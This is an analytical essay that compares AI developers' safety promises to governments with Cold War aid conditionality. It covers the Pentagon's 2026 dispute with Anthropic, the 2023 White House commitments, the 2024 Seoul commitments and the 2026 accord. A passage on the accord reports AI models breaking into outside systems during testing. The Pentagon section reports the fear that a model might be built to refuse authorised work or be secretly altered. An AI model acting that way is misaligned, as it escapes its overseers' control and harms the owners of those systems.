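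In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

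Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. Hegseth then announced the label and barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. His formal decision of 3 March was much narrower in legal effect and excluded Anthropic from procurement for national security systems.

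#### The reasons each side gave

Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, must decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, added in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation, and that its statements to the press had become increasingly hostile. Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its bans. The radio station WFMD quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do with Claude than about who had the right to set the limits.

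In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the government's case in milder terms for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a company may decline government business, but that a military that depends on a supplier faces operational uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that removing the limits would erode its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

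#### The litigation

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, but her injunction (2026) left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the label issued under the other law. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial risk to one company against interference with military technology during an active conflict.

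On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and argued instead that a future version might arrive secretly altered. Lin found no evidence for this. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

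The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

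The rulings rest on different laws, but they also disagree about whether a supplier's open refusal is a reason to suspect it of secret interference. Lin thought Anthropic's refusal was not grounds for suspicion, since the company had stated its limits and offered to leave. The majority in Washington gave the Pentagon more room to act on suspicion. Lin's view fits the public facts better, because a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections first. But the majority's worry has some basis, since a developer could train a model to refuse certain tasks, and a customer might not discover this until it needed them done.

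Neither ruling overturned the other. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling went against the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

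#### What the pressure achieved

The contract gave the Pentagon little leverage because it was worth at most $100 million a year, about half of one per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue in early 2026. The boycott and the label were far more dangerous to the company. Anthropic told the California court that, if the measures stood, they could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about dealing with it.

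Even so, Anthropic kept the two bans. As the decision rule predicts, the pressure had worked on the restrictions Anthropic cared less about, but the last two were evidently worth more to it than the expected loss. Anthropic may have valued its founding purpose very highly, or feared losing staff and customers if it gave in. It could also turn to the courts, as few besieged governments have been able to, and may have expected them to strike down the worst of the penalties. That would have made L much smaller than the headlines suggested.

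The Pentagon's conduct showed signs of reverse leverage. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act, as if Claude were essential, even though the label treated Claude as a danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Lin treated this behaviour as evidence that the government did not believe its own security claims. It also fits a patron that wants to punish a client it can't easily do without. The administration was also divided. In September a senior Pentagon official had to restate the policy after remarks by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist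 despite Lutnick comments*).

The government could nevertheless go much further against Anthropic than it had against Egypt, because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Competition between developers strengthens a government that wants fewer restrictions, because it can give the work to whichever company objects least. Competition helps much less when a government wants more testing or a slower release, because every rival has reason to resist these too. Threatening all of them at once would put the government's whole supply of frontier AI at risk.

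## Support with and without conditions in wars and aid programmes

The Pentagon told Anthropic what it wanted, set a deadline and named the penalty. Patrons at war have seldom been so explicit with their clients, and have more often sent money first and hoped that a grateful ally would take their advice. Ladwig compared the two methods in three Cold War conflicts. *The Forgotten Front (Book Review)* (Byers, 2018) reports that client governments almost always complied when aid depended on it, and never did when the United States gave aid unconditionally.

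### Paying before and paying after

With inducement, a patron gives support without an explicit bargain and hopes the client will reform in response. With conditionality, the patron gives support only after, or only as long as, the client does what they agreed.

| | Inducement | Conditionality |
|---|---|---|
| What the patron offers | Money, arms and public praise, along with advice about reform | Money and arms, each portion tied to a named reform |
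| When it pays | Before the reform | After the reform, or in instalments as the reform proceeds |
| Who checks | Often nobody in particular, since payment doesn't depend on the answer | The patron's advisers, embassy or auditors, before each payment |
| After a breach | More advice, and often more aid | The next payment stops until the client complies |

The methods differ most in what happens when the patron does nothing. Under inducement, the patron has already paid, so punishing a breach requires an unpleasant new step, such as cancelling next year's programme. A patron that pays afterwards only has to hold back the money. Paying afterwards should therefore raise r in the decision rule q × r × L > c, where r is the chance that the patron acts on a breach it has noticed.

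In an early paper, *Assisting Counterinsurgents*, Ladwig (2009) called the two methods "persuasion" and "tough love". He drew part of the case for tough love from development lending, where the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund pay out loans in instalments, known as tranches, and can hold back the later ones. A 1999 World Bank evaluation found that when the Bank paid after the reform, African governments improved their policies and put less pressure on the Bank to pay if they had missed a condition.

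Inducement also has a serious argument in its favour. A ruler about to dismiss loyal generals wants to be sure his backer will stand by him, and he loses less face by accepting a gift than by giving in to a threat. American officials made this argument repeatedly during the wars Ladwig studied.

### How Ladwig tested the two methods

Ladwig's cases are the Philippines from 1946 to 1954, South Vietnam under Diem from 1955 to 1963, and El Salvador from 1979 to 1991. In each, Washington thought the country strategically important, and the government depended on American aid but resisted American advice. Ladwig searched the archives for what he calls influence events, which begin when the client opposes something Washington wants. For each event, he records whether the Americans offered support to win the client over or made support conditional, and whether the client gave way. Fair puts the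 total number of events at twenty-six.

This design allows comparisons within and between wars. Ladwig also checked whether the amount of help could explain the results. In 1952 the Philippines received about $271 million in American aid, in 2007 dollars, and had 64 American advisers. South Vietnam received about $634 million in 1963 and had 21,000 advisers, one for every twelve of its soldiers. The Philippine government defeated its rebels, while Diem's government in South Vietnam did not. South Vietnam's war was also harder because North Vietnam supported the insurgents, so we can't conclude from these figures that aid did harm. But it is difficult to argue that the Philippines succeeded because it got more help.

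### The Philippines

By late 1949 the Huks, communist-led peasant guerrillas, had about 15,000 full-time fighters. President Elpidio Quirino, who had just won an openly fraudulent election, fought them with the Philippine Constabulary, a paramilitary police force under the Interior Ministry that burned villages and had helped rig the vote. The United States wanted him to shrink the Constabulary and put it under the armed forces, and made a specific portion of its military aid conditional on that change.

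Quirino agreed and then stalled, and later offered a partial reorganisation that left the Interior Ministry in operational control. The Americans withheld the supplies until he merged the Constabulary into the armed forces in July 1950. A major shipment arrived the next day. Washington used the same method to get Ramon Magsaysay, a respected congressman and former guerrilla, appointed defence secretary. It paid $50 million in economic aid only after the government had balanced its budget and passed a minimum wage law. By 1955 fewer than 1,000 Huks were still fighting.

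The Constabulary reform was nearly reversed. After Quirino's party lost the Senate elections of 1951, it tried to take the force back from the defence secretary, and Washington had to threaten another cut in military aid. During the presidential campaign of 1953, the party put loyalists into key Constabulary posts anyway. By then the Americans were working to replace Quirino. They secretly brokered Magsaysay's nomination by the opposition, and the CIA had paid to set up the group that monitored the vote. The ambassador warned Quirino that Congress would end all aid to a government that took office through fraud. Magsaysay won twice as many votes as Quirino. Conditions on aid produced the reform, but the change of president did much to secure it, and Washington will not often find a replacement like Magsaysay.

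### South Vietnam

Early in 1961 the Kennedy administration offered to pay for 20,000 more South Vietnamese soldiers. In return it asked Diem to broaden his government, reduce corruption and restore a coherent chain of command. The American ambassador, Elbridge Durbrow, wanted to hold back the military aid until Diem acted. Diem announced reforms, carried out few of them, and complained in public that Washington was denying his country the means to defend itself. In March, Washington replaced Durbrow with Frederick Nolting, who was told to win Diem's trust. In May it approved the aid without most of the reforms it had asked for.

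That December the Americans tried again. After a long bargaining session, Diem agreed to take specified steps before he received more support. Washington then rushed in equipment and advisers without waiting for him to take those steps.

An episode like this is hard to classify because it began as conditionality and became inducement when the patron backed down. If a scholar counts every abandoned condition as an inducement, conditionality can hardly fail, and the main finding becomes true partly by definition. A patron choosing a policy needs to know how often conditions work once announced, including those it will later drop. That rate must be lower than the rate for conditions it keeps.

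Washington did carry out a threat in October 1963. It suspended a programme that financed 40 per cent of South Vietnam's imports, and cut off aid to the special forces until they went to fight under the general staff. Diem's brother commanded these forces and had used them against dissidents. Diem soon put them under the general staff's command, and he began to sound more open to other American demands. On 2 November his own generals overthrew and killed him, so nobody knows how much more he would have conceded. The cuts may also have encouraged the generals to act.

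### El Salvador

El Salvador offers the best test because, as Ladwig explains in an interview with Good Authority, Washington changed its method several times during one war. President Carter used conditions to press for elections, with some success. President Reagan's officials also wanted reform, but they dropped the conditions because they believed a confident government would be more willing to listen. By 1983 they accepted that this wasn't working.

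The Americans wanted the Salvadoran government, among other things, to act against the death squads, which murdered the regime's opponents. At the end of 1983 Vice President George H. W. Bush went secretly to El Salvador and listed the reforms required for aid to continue. A period of political reform followed, and in 1984 Napoleón Duarte became the country's first democratically elected president. Congress and the White House were pleased and mostly stopped insisting on conditions. Reform halted and political violence returned. When Bush became president, his administration restored the conditions and pressed the government to negotiate with the rebels.

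The timing supports Ladwig, since reform advanced when conditions were in place and stalled when they were not, while the country and its elite stayed largely the same. The last round is weaker evidence because the Cold War was ending at the same time.

### What the comparison can support

*Article Review 69* (Ucko 2017) assesses the journal article in which Ladwig first published his findings on El Salvador. The article covers sixteen episodes, only three of them inducements. Even if all three failed, the method might still work half the time, since such a method would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. If Ladwig's book counts the episodes in the same way, the Philippines and Vietnam add only ten more. Ucko expects a larger sample to give the same answer, and he finds the conclusion almost too obvious to need proof. His more important doubts concern what the episodes measure.

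Washington was dealing with several clients at once. Duarte wanted some of the reforms himself, but he couldn't control his army. Washington was also divided, since Congress imposed conditions that Reagan's White House resisted. In the last years of the war, the Americans attached conditions to military aid while economic aid kept flowing. They had also arranged to restore the military aid if the rebels misbehaved. When the rebels shot down an American helicopter in 1991, Washington restored the aid, and the army attacked so hard that it endangered the peace talks. This makes it difficult to tell which method Washington was using at that point, or which client it was trying to influence.

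Ucko also asks whether the patron's advice was good. Strict conditions can impose bad policies as easily as good ones. In 1984 the American aid agency made the Salvadoran government adopt austerity measures, which counts as a success for conditionality, but thousands of people protested and the economy grew by only 1 per cent between 1984 and 1989.

In *Take the Money and Run*, the political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton (2017) rejects the idea that reform won the war in El Salvador. She argues that the government kept power through a campaign of terror and attrition against insurgents and civilians, that the elites took American support but resisted the reforms, and that luck played a large part in the outcome. In *El Salvador, 1979–92*, Baker (2019) also disputes the popular account of a cheap and successful intervention. He thinks the war fits the agency problem better.

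Ladwig and Hazelton partly address different questions. Ladwig asks whether the government gave way on a particular demand, while Hazelton asks what kept it in power and how much the country changed. An elite can hold an election, prosecute a few officers and still protect most of its wealth. Ladwig and Hazelton agree that the Salvadorans resisted reform, but disagree about whether the concessions Washington extracted mattered. Counting episodes can't settle that, because it gives a token prosecution the same weight as a peace negotiation.

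El Salvador's habit of depending on donors also seems to have persisted after the war. Donors provided about $400 million a year from 1992, according to Boyce (1995), *External Assistance and the Peace Process in El Salvador*. The government wanted foreigners to pay for peace, and several big lenders, including the international financial institutions, did not use their loans to press it to raise more money at home. It made almost no tax or budget reforms to do so.

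Patrons may also attach conditions mainly where they expect them to work. In Vietnam, Washington dropped its demands in the spring of 1961 as the situation in neighbouring Laos deteriorated. If patrons give freely when frightened and bargain when calm, conditions will accompany success because both depend on how much the patron fears losing. Advising a frightened patron to attach conditions would not reduce that fear.

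Two pieces of evidence weigh against this explanation. In mid-1950 the Huks were capturing towns less than fifty miles from Manila, and the Americans still held back supplies until Quirino moved the Constabulary. In Iraq, American generals with similar powers behaved quite differently from one another. David Petraeus, who ran the training of Iraqi forces from 2004, told the interim prime minister, Ayad Allawi, that he would withdraw support from an elite counter-terrorism unit if Allawi took personal control of it. By Petraeus's account, which Iraqi officials later confirmed to Metz, Allawi backed down. Petraeus's superior at the time, George Casey, had at least as much leverage but relied on persuasion, with little success. The generals' temperaments seem to explain their choice of method better than the state of the war does, so this comparison comes closer to a fair test than the Cold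 War cases do, though it covers only a handful of decisions.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim that clients comply more often when a patron actually withholds aid. It doesn't show that compliance lasts after the pressure stops, and the cases of the Philippines and El Salvador suggest that it tends not to.

### Why patrons rarely use conditions

Conditions may work better, but patrons rarely use them, partly because they fear that the client will collapse. This fear gives the client reverse leverage. In Ladwig's cases, American officials repeatedly argued against threatening a friendly government while the war was getting worse.

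Another reason is the US Army's bureaucratic interests, which Metz blames for its preference for persuasion. She describes four escalating methods: teaching, persuasion, conditionality and direct command, in which the patron's officers run the client's units themselves. Advisers can combine these methods, but in Iraq they almost never went beyond persuasion. Her evidence includes more than a hundred interviews and 317 oral histories from advisers.

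According to Metz, the Army wants to keep civilians out of its affairs, protect its main job of fighting, and keep its training programmes running smoothly. Persuasion suits all three aims. The Army can report friendly meetings as progress, while suspending a programme may bring press coverage and questions from Congress. One adviser recalled that he could write whatever he liked about the militias controlling the Iraqi forces, as long as he marked the forces' readiness green.

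The Army also teaches its advisers that persuasion is right and pressure backfires. Reading lists for its newer advisory brigades include *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. Casey met Prime Minister Maliki three times a week to build trust. When Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Casey to press Maliki harder, Casey refused, arguing that an adviser should defer to the leader of a sovereign country.

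Drawing on archives and interviews with military advisers, Chinchilla concludes that personal relationships in El Salvador gave Washington influence that didn't depend on rewards or threats. Advisers are not neutral judges of their own influence, but they also supplied information, which a patron needs before it can enforce any condition.

Aid agencies have a further motive to pay, because their officials often do better by spending a budget than by saving it. The Wapenhans report, an internal World Bank review from 1992, criticised a culture that rewarded staff for getting loans approved rather than for what the loans achieved. A manager who withholds a payment has to explain an unspent budget and an angry government, instead of reporting that the programme is on schedule.

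### The Samaritan's dilemma

Even a donor with no career to protect may find it hard to refuse help, as the economist James Buchanan explained in his 1975 essay "The Samaritan's Dilemma". A donor who cares about a recipient wants the recipient to make an effort, but would rather help an idle recipient than let one suffer. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for each side from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with reform as the recipient's effort.

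| | Recipient reforms | Recipient does not reform |
|---|---|---|
| Donor gives | Donor 4, recipient 3 | Donor 3, recipient 4 |
| Donor refuses | Donor 2, recipient 2 | Donor 1, recipient 1 |

The donor is better off giving whatever the recipient does, since 4 beats 2 and 3 beats 1. The recipient can see this, so it skips the reform and gets 4 instead of 3. The donor ends up with its second-best outcome.

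If the donor could bind itself to refuse aid to a recipient that does not reform, the recipient would have to choose between reform with aid, worth 3, and no reform and no aid, worth 1. It would reform, and the donor would get 4. But once the recipient has failed to reform, the donor gets 1 by refusing and 3 by paying, so it wants to break its own rule. Buchanan's suggestions included giving the decision to an agent who would apply the rule even then.

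The same reasoning covers a patron at war if "suffering" means the client's defeat. The important difference is that Buchanan's Samaritan helps out of kindness, whereas Washington mostly feared losing an ally. That fear can end when a patron's interests change, as it did in El Salvador when the Cold War ended, but a kind donor has no similar way out of the dilemma.

### Svensson's remedy

In a 2003 paper, "Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it?", the economist Jakob Svensson reported no link between how well governments had met the conditions of World Bank reform loans and how much of the promised money they received. The Bank was in effect using inducement, even though its contracts contained conditions.

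Svensson blamed donors' usual practice of setting aside a sum for each country in advance. Suppose a donor has $100 million and promises $50 million each to countries A and B. If A misses its conditions, the donor pays anyway, as A expected, because the money may still help A's poor somewhat and would help no one if left unspent.

Svensson's remedy is to promise the $100 million to A and B together and divide it according to which does better. Money withheld from A goes to B, so the official can refuse A and still spend the whole budget. Comparing the two countries also helps the donor judge effort. If a fall in world prices has hurt both, both will do badly, and the donor can see that A's poor results were not entirely A's fault.

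The United States took a similar approach in 2004, when it set up the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency that chooses which countries to fund partly by comparing their policies with those of others with similar incomes.

Competition among recipients does little, though, if they all neglect the reform equally, and it can deny aid to the people who need it most because their government is the worst. A patron at war usually can't use competition at all, because no other government is available to fight the same rebels. The United States could not have sent Diem's money to a rival government in Saigon without first overthrowing Diem. Governments can choose among several AI developers, but all of them may resist the same reform.

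### What a condition needs in order to hold

The Constabulary deal of 1950 had features that weaker conditions lack. The Americans asked for one specific change, which Quirino had the authority to make and their own officers could verify. The supplies came in separate portions, so Washington could withhold one without abandoning the Philippines.

A condition has to be specific, because a patron can declare a vague one met whenever it wants to pay. Ladwig told Good Authority that Congress attached conditions to all non-humanitarian aid to Pakistan in 2011, but they were so broad that Pakistan could always be said to be making progress. The Obama administration also invoked national security to avoid suspending aid. Ladwig recommends "easily measureable metrics and clear deadlines".

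The patron must also be able to observe the result, so "remove this general" is a usable condition and "reduce corruption" is not. But a measure that is easy to check may not reflect what the patron wants. In Iraq the Army could count the soldiers it had trained and the rifles it had handed out, although many of the soldiers were absent and some of the rifles had gone to the black market. A good condition covers something visible and hard to fake, such as who commands a unit.

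The client must also be able to do what the patron demands. Withholding aid from Duarte could not make his army obey him. According to an analysis published by Harvard's Belfer Center, governments able and willing to reform tend to do so early, so those that end up fighting a full insurgency are often the ones that can't. When another faction is the obstacle, the patron does better to penalise that faction. The 1963 cut to Diem's special forces, for example, fell on the unit whose conduct Washington wanted to change.

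Paying aid in stages makes a threat to withhold it easier to believe. Ladwig takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a donor could answer each small misuse of funds with a cut too small to rupture the relationship. A few early cuts would teach the client to expect more. Suppose a government values its aid at 100 and its loss from reform at 30, and the patron notices every violation. If the government sees only a 0.1 chance that the patron would cancel all the aid, its expected loss from refusing is 10, so it refuses. If the aid is instead split into ten payments of 10 and the reform into ten equal steps, the government loses 3 by taking each step. The patron is far more likely to withhold a single payment, say with a chance of 0.6, so the expected loss from refusing a step is 6 and the government takes it. This works only if the reform can be divided into steps.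 A client may complete the easy ones, collect the money and stop before the one that threatens it, so the largest payments should follow the hardest steps.

Finally, the patron has to be able to bear the consequences of punishing the client, as the United States could when it threatened to withhold supplies from individual Iraqi brigades. The threat is weaker if another backer will step in. When the United States insisted on its conditions in late 1961, Diem approached France and Taiwan for equipment and trainers, and the Americans added $160 million to their offer.

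The patron also has to reward the client for complying, or the client has no reason to take the next step. Early in 1951 Quirino's government complained that it had carried out difficult reforms and received little in return. Washington released $10 million for new battalions, but withheld other military aid until Quirino dealt with corruption in the armed forces and, in particular, removed their chief of staff.

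## What AI developers promised governments and what they did

In 1950 American officials could hold back a shipment of supplies until President Quirino reorganised his police. The Biden administration had no similar aid to withhold when it asked seven AI companies for safety promises in July 2023. The companies were growing fast on private money, and the government mostly offered them recognition. Developers have since made two more large sets of promises to governments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and at the White House in September 2026. How much each set is worth depends partly on what the government gave in return and what it could take away from a company that broke its promises.

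### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. All sixteen made essentially the same eight promises:

- have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- protect model weights against theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
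- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

The July version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore release an untested model as capable as GPT-4 and still keep its word. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

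In return, the companies got public credit from the president and some practical help. For example, officials held a meeting on cybersecurity threats at companies' request, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration's only threat was the prospect of regulation. It said in the White House's July announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that it would write an executive order and pursue legislation, and the companies meant their promises to last until regulation covered the same issues.

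This threat was weak because it applied equally to companies that kept their promises and companies that did not. Biden signed the order in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Nobody cancelled the promises, but little remained to enforce them. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but when the first seven companies signed, the reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the companies and the White House had not settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

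### What the scores measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. They drew 30 indicators from the wording of the eight promises, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it met. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

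The average score was 52 per cent in the paper's abstract but 53 in its body. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for that promise, and eleven companies met none.

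These averages cover companies with very different businesses. Some signatories develop few models or none, and scored zero for protecting model weights even though they had few or none to protect. The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and images, includes full marks for companies whose products generate neither.

The individual indicators are more informative. Every company reported what its models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, and only they showed that their red-teaming covered all the dangers listed in the promise. This pattern fits the expectation that developers keep easy promises more reliably than demanding ones, although secrecy could explain part of it.

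A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only the promise on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements to itself. A company can also earn a point without keeping its promise well. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, but an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that "we basically failed at the process" when the company tested its model GPT-4o in a single week, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first promises.

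In the same article, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch, said that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who report flaws excluded problems with the models themselves. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had full marks for that promise too, so either it had widened the scheme or the scoring was more lenient than his. The promise was loose enough to allow both judgements, and he conceded that even a scheme with large exclusions arguably complied.

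It's also hard to know whether the promises changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and those that signed in September scored about 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the promises better. To measure the promises' effect, we would need the companies' scores from before July 2023, or scores for similar companies that never signed.

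These scores are more informative about the chance that somebody notices a breach (q in the decision rule q × r × L > c) than about compliance. An outsider could not have found out from Meta's public documents whether the company was protecting its model weights at the end of 2024. The White House could have asked the companies privately, but it set up no procedure for monitoring them.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

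The companies at the AI Seoul Summit also made eight promises, one of them much stricter than anything in the 2023 list. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the level at which it considered risks intolerable, and it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

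The sixteen original signatories included Zhipu of China, Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Samsung of South Korea, as well as the large American developers. No single government had authority over all of them. The hosts, Britain and South Korea, gave the companies a place in an international announcement but could take nothing substantial away from a company that failed to deliver. But they had asked each company to publish a document by a given date, which was easy to check.

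Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks. Even if signatories wrote all twelve, at least eight of the twenty had published nothing that METR recognised as a framework. xAI had a draft ready for the Paris summit and published its final version in August 2025.

The companies did worse on the promise to halt development. Four of the twelve frameworks contained no conditions for halting, so at most eight of the twenty signatories had put the strictest part of the Seoul promise into their own policies. Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

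### The accord of September 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the companies had their own reasons to want a visible agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models got into outside systems during testing. On 29 September, the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

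The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page of text and one page of signatures. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump signed the accord, as did Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft and Amazon, which made both the 2023 and the Seoul promises, did not sign.

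Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that its models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
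2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve. They accepted that the steps might become law and said they would carry them out either way. None of the four layers includes the 2023 promises to protect model weights and to report publicly on what models can do.

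The accord's design resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But a listed company's auditor applies accounting rules that the company didn't write, and a regulator can punish both of them. The accord has neither feature. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reports that companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and it found no mention of consequences for a company that fails to comply.

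Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to Duball, he also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. If he is right, the outside audit is the hardest of the four layers to carry out, and the accord gives auditors no powers to make it easier.

The government's contribution was to refrain from regulating the companies. The accord formalised self-regulation as Washington's answer to the hacking incidents, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The government could end this restraint by backing a law, but Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject, and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change and the lack of consensus had made the proposals in an earlier House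 report obsolete. The companies therefore have little reason to fear a law, so r is low.

The government has other ways to hold developers to their promises. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as deception of consumers. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. The accord does not tie contracts or approvals to the four layers. Earlier that year, his administration had also tried to drive Anthropic out of federal business because the company would not drop two restrictions on military use. A developer that followed both events could reasonably conclude that the government was more willing to punish a company for refusing military work than for neglecting safety.

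### The first deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei over the military's use of Claude. The White House published the following deadlines on the evening of the meeting.

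| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap for its internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting by that date. The White House described the other four items as things the companies had agreed or committed to do. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding".

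The deadlines come in an awkward order. Each company is to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum standards the auditor will apply. The board committee is to review compliance by the day those standards are due, so its first meeting may have little to review except plans. A company that already has good controls could do better, but the deadlines do not require it to. Stan points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

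The roadmap is the only item companies have explicitly agreed to announce. A company could hire an auditor without naming it, and the public would have to take its word that it had done so. Still, these dates let journalists ask six companies on 1 January whether they have done what they agreed to, which the 2023 promises did not.

### Comparing the promises

The table checks the AI companies' promises for the features that made the Constabulary deal of 1950 work.

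| Promise | Specific? | Observable? | Staged? | Backed by a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Rarely. "Protecting children" could mean almost anything | Mostly not. Only one promise in eight required publication | No | Weakly. Regulation might come whether or not a company complied |
| Seoul, 2024 | Partly. A framework was due by a date, but each company chose its own thresholds | Publication was, but the promise to stop is much harder to check | One deadline | No |
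| Accord, September 2026 | Partly. It names who checks, but sets no standard to check against | Mostly not. Findings can stay private | No | Weakly. A law is a distant possibility |
| Deadlines, December 2026 | Yes for hiring an auditor, no for the content of the standards | Partly. Companies must announce only the roadmap | Two dates | None announced |

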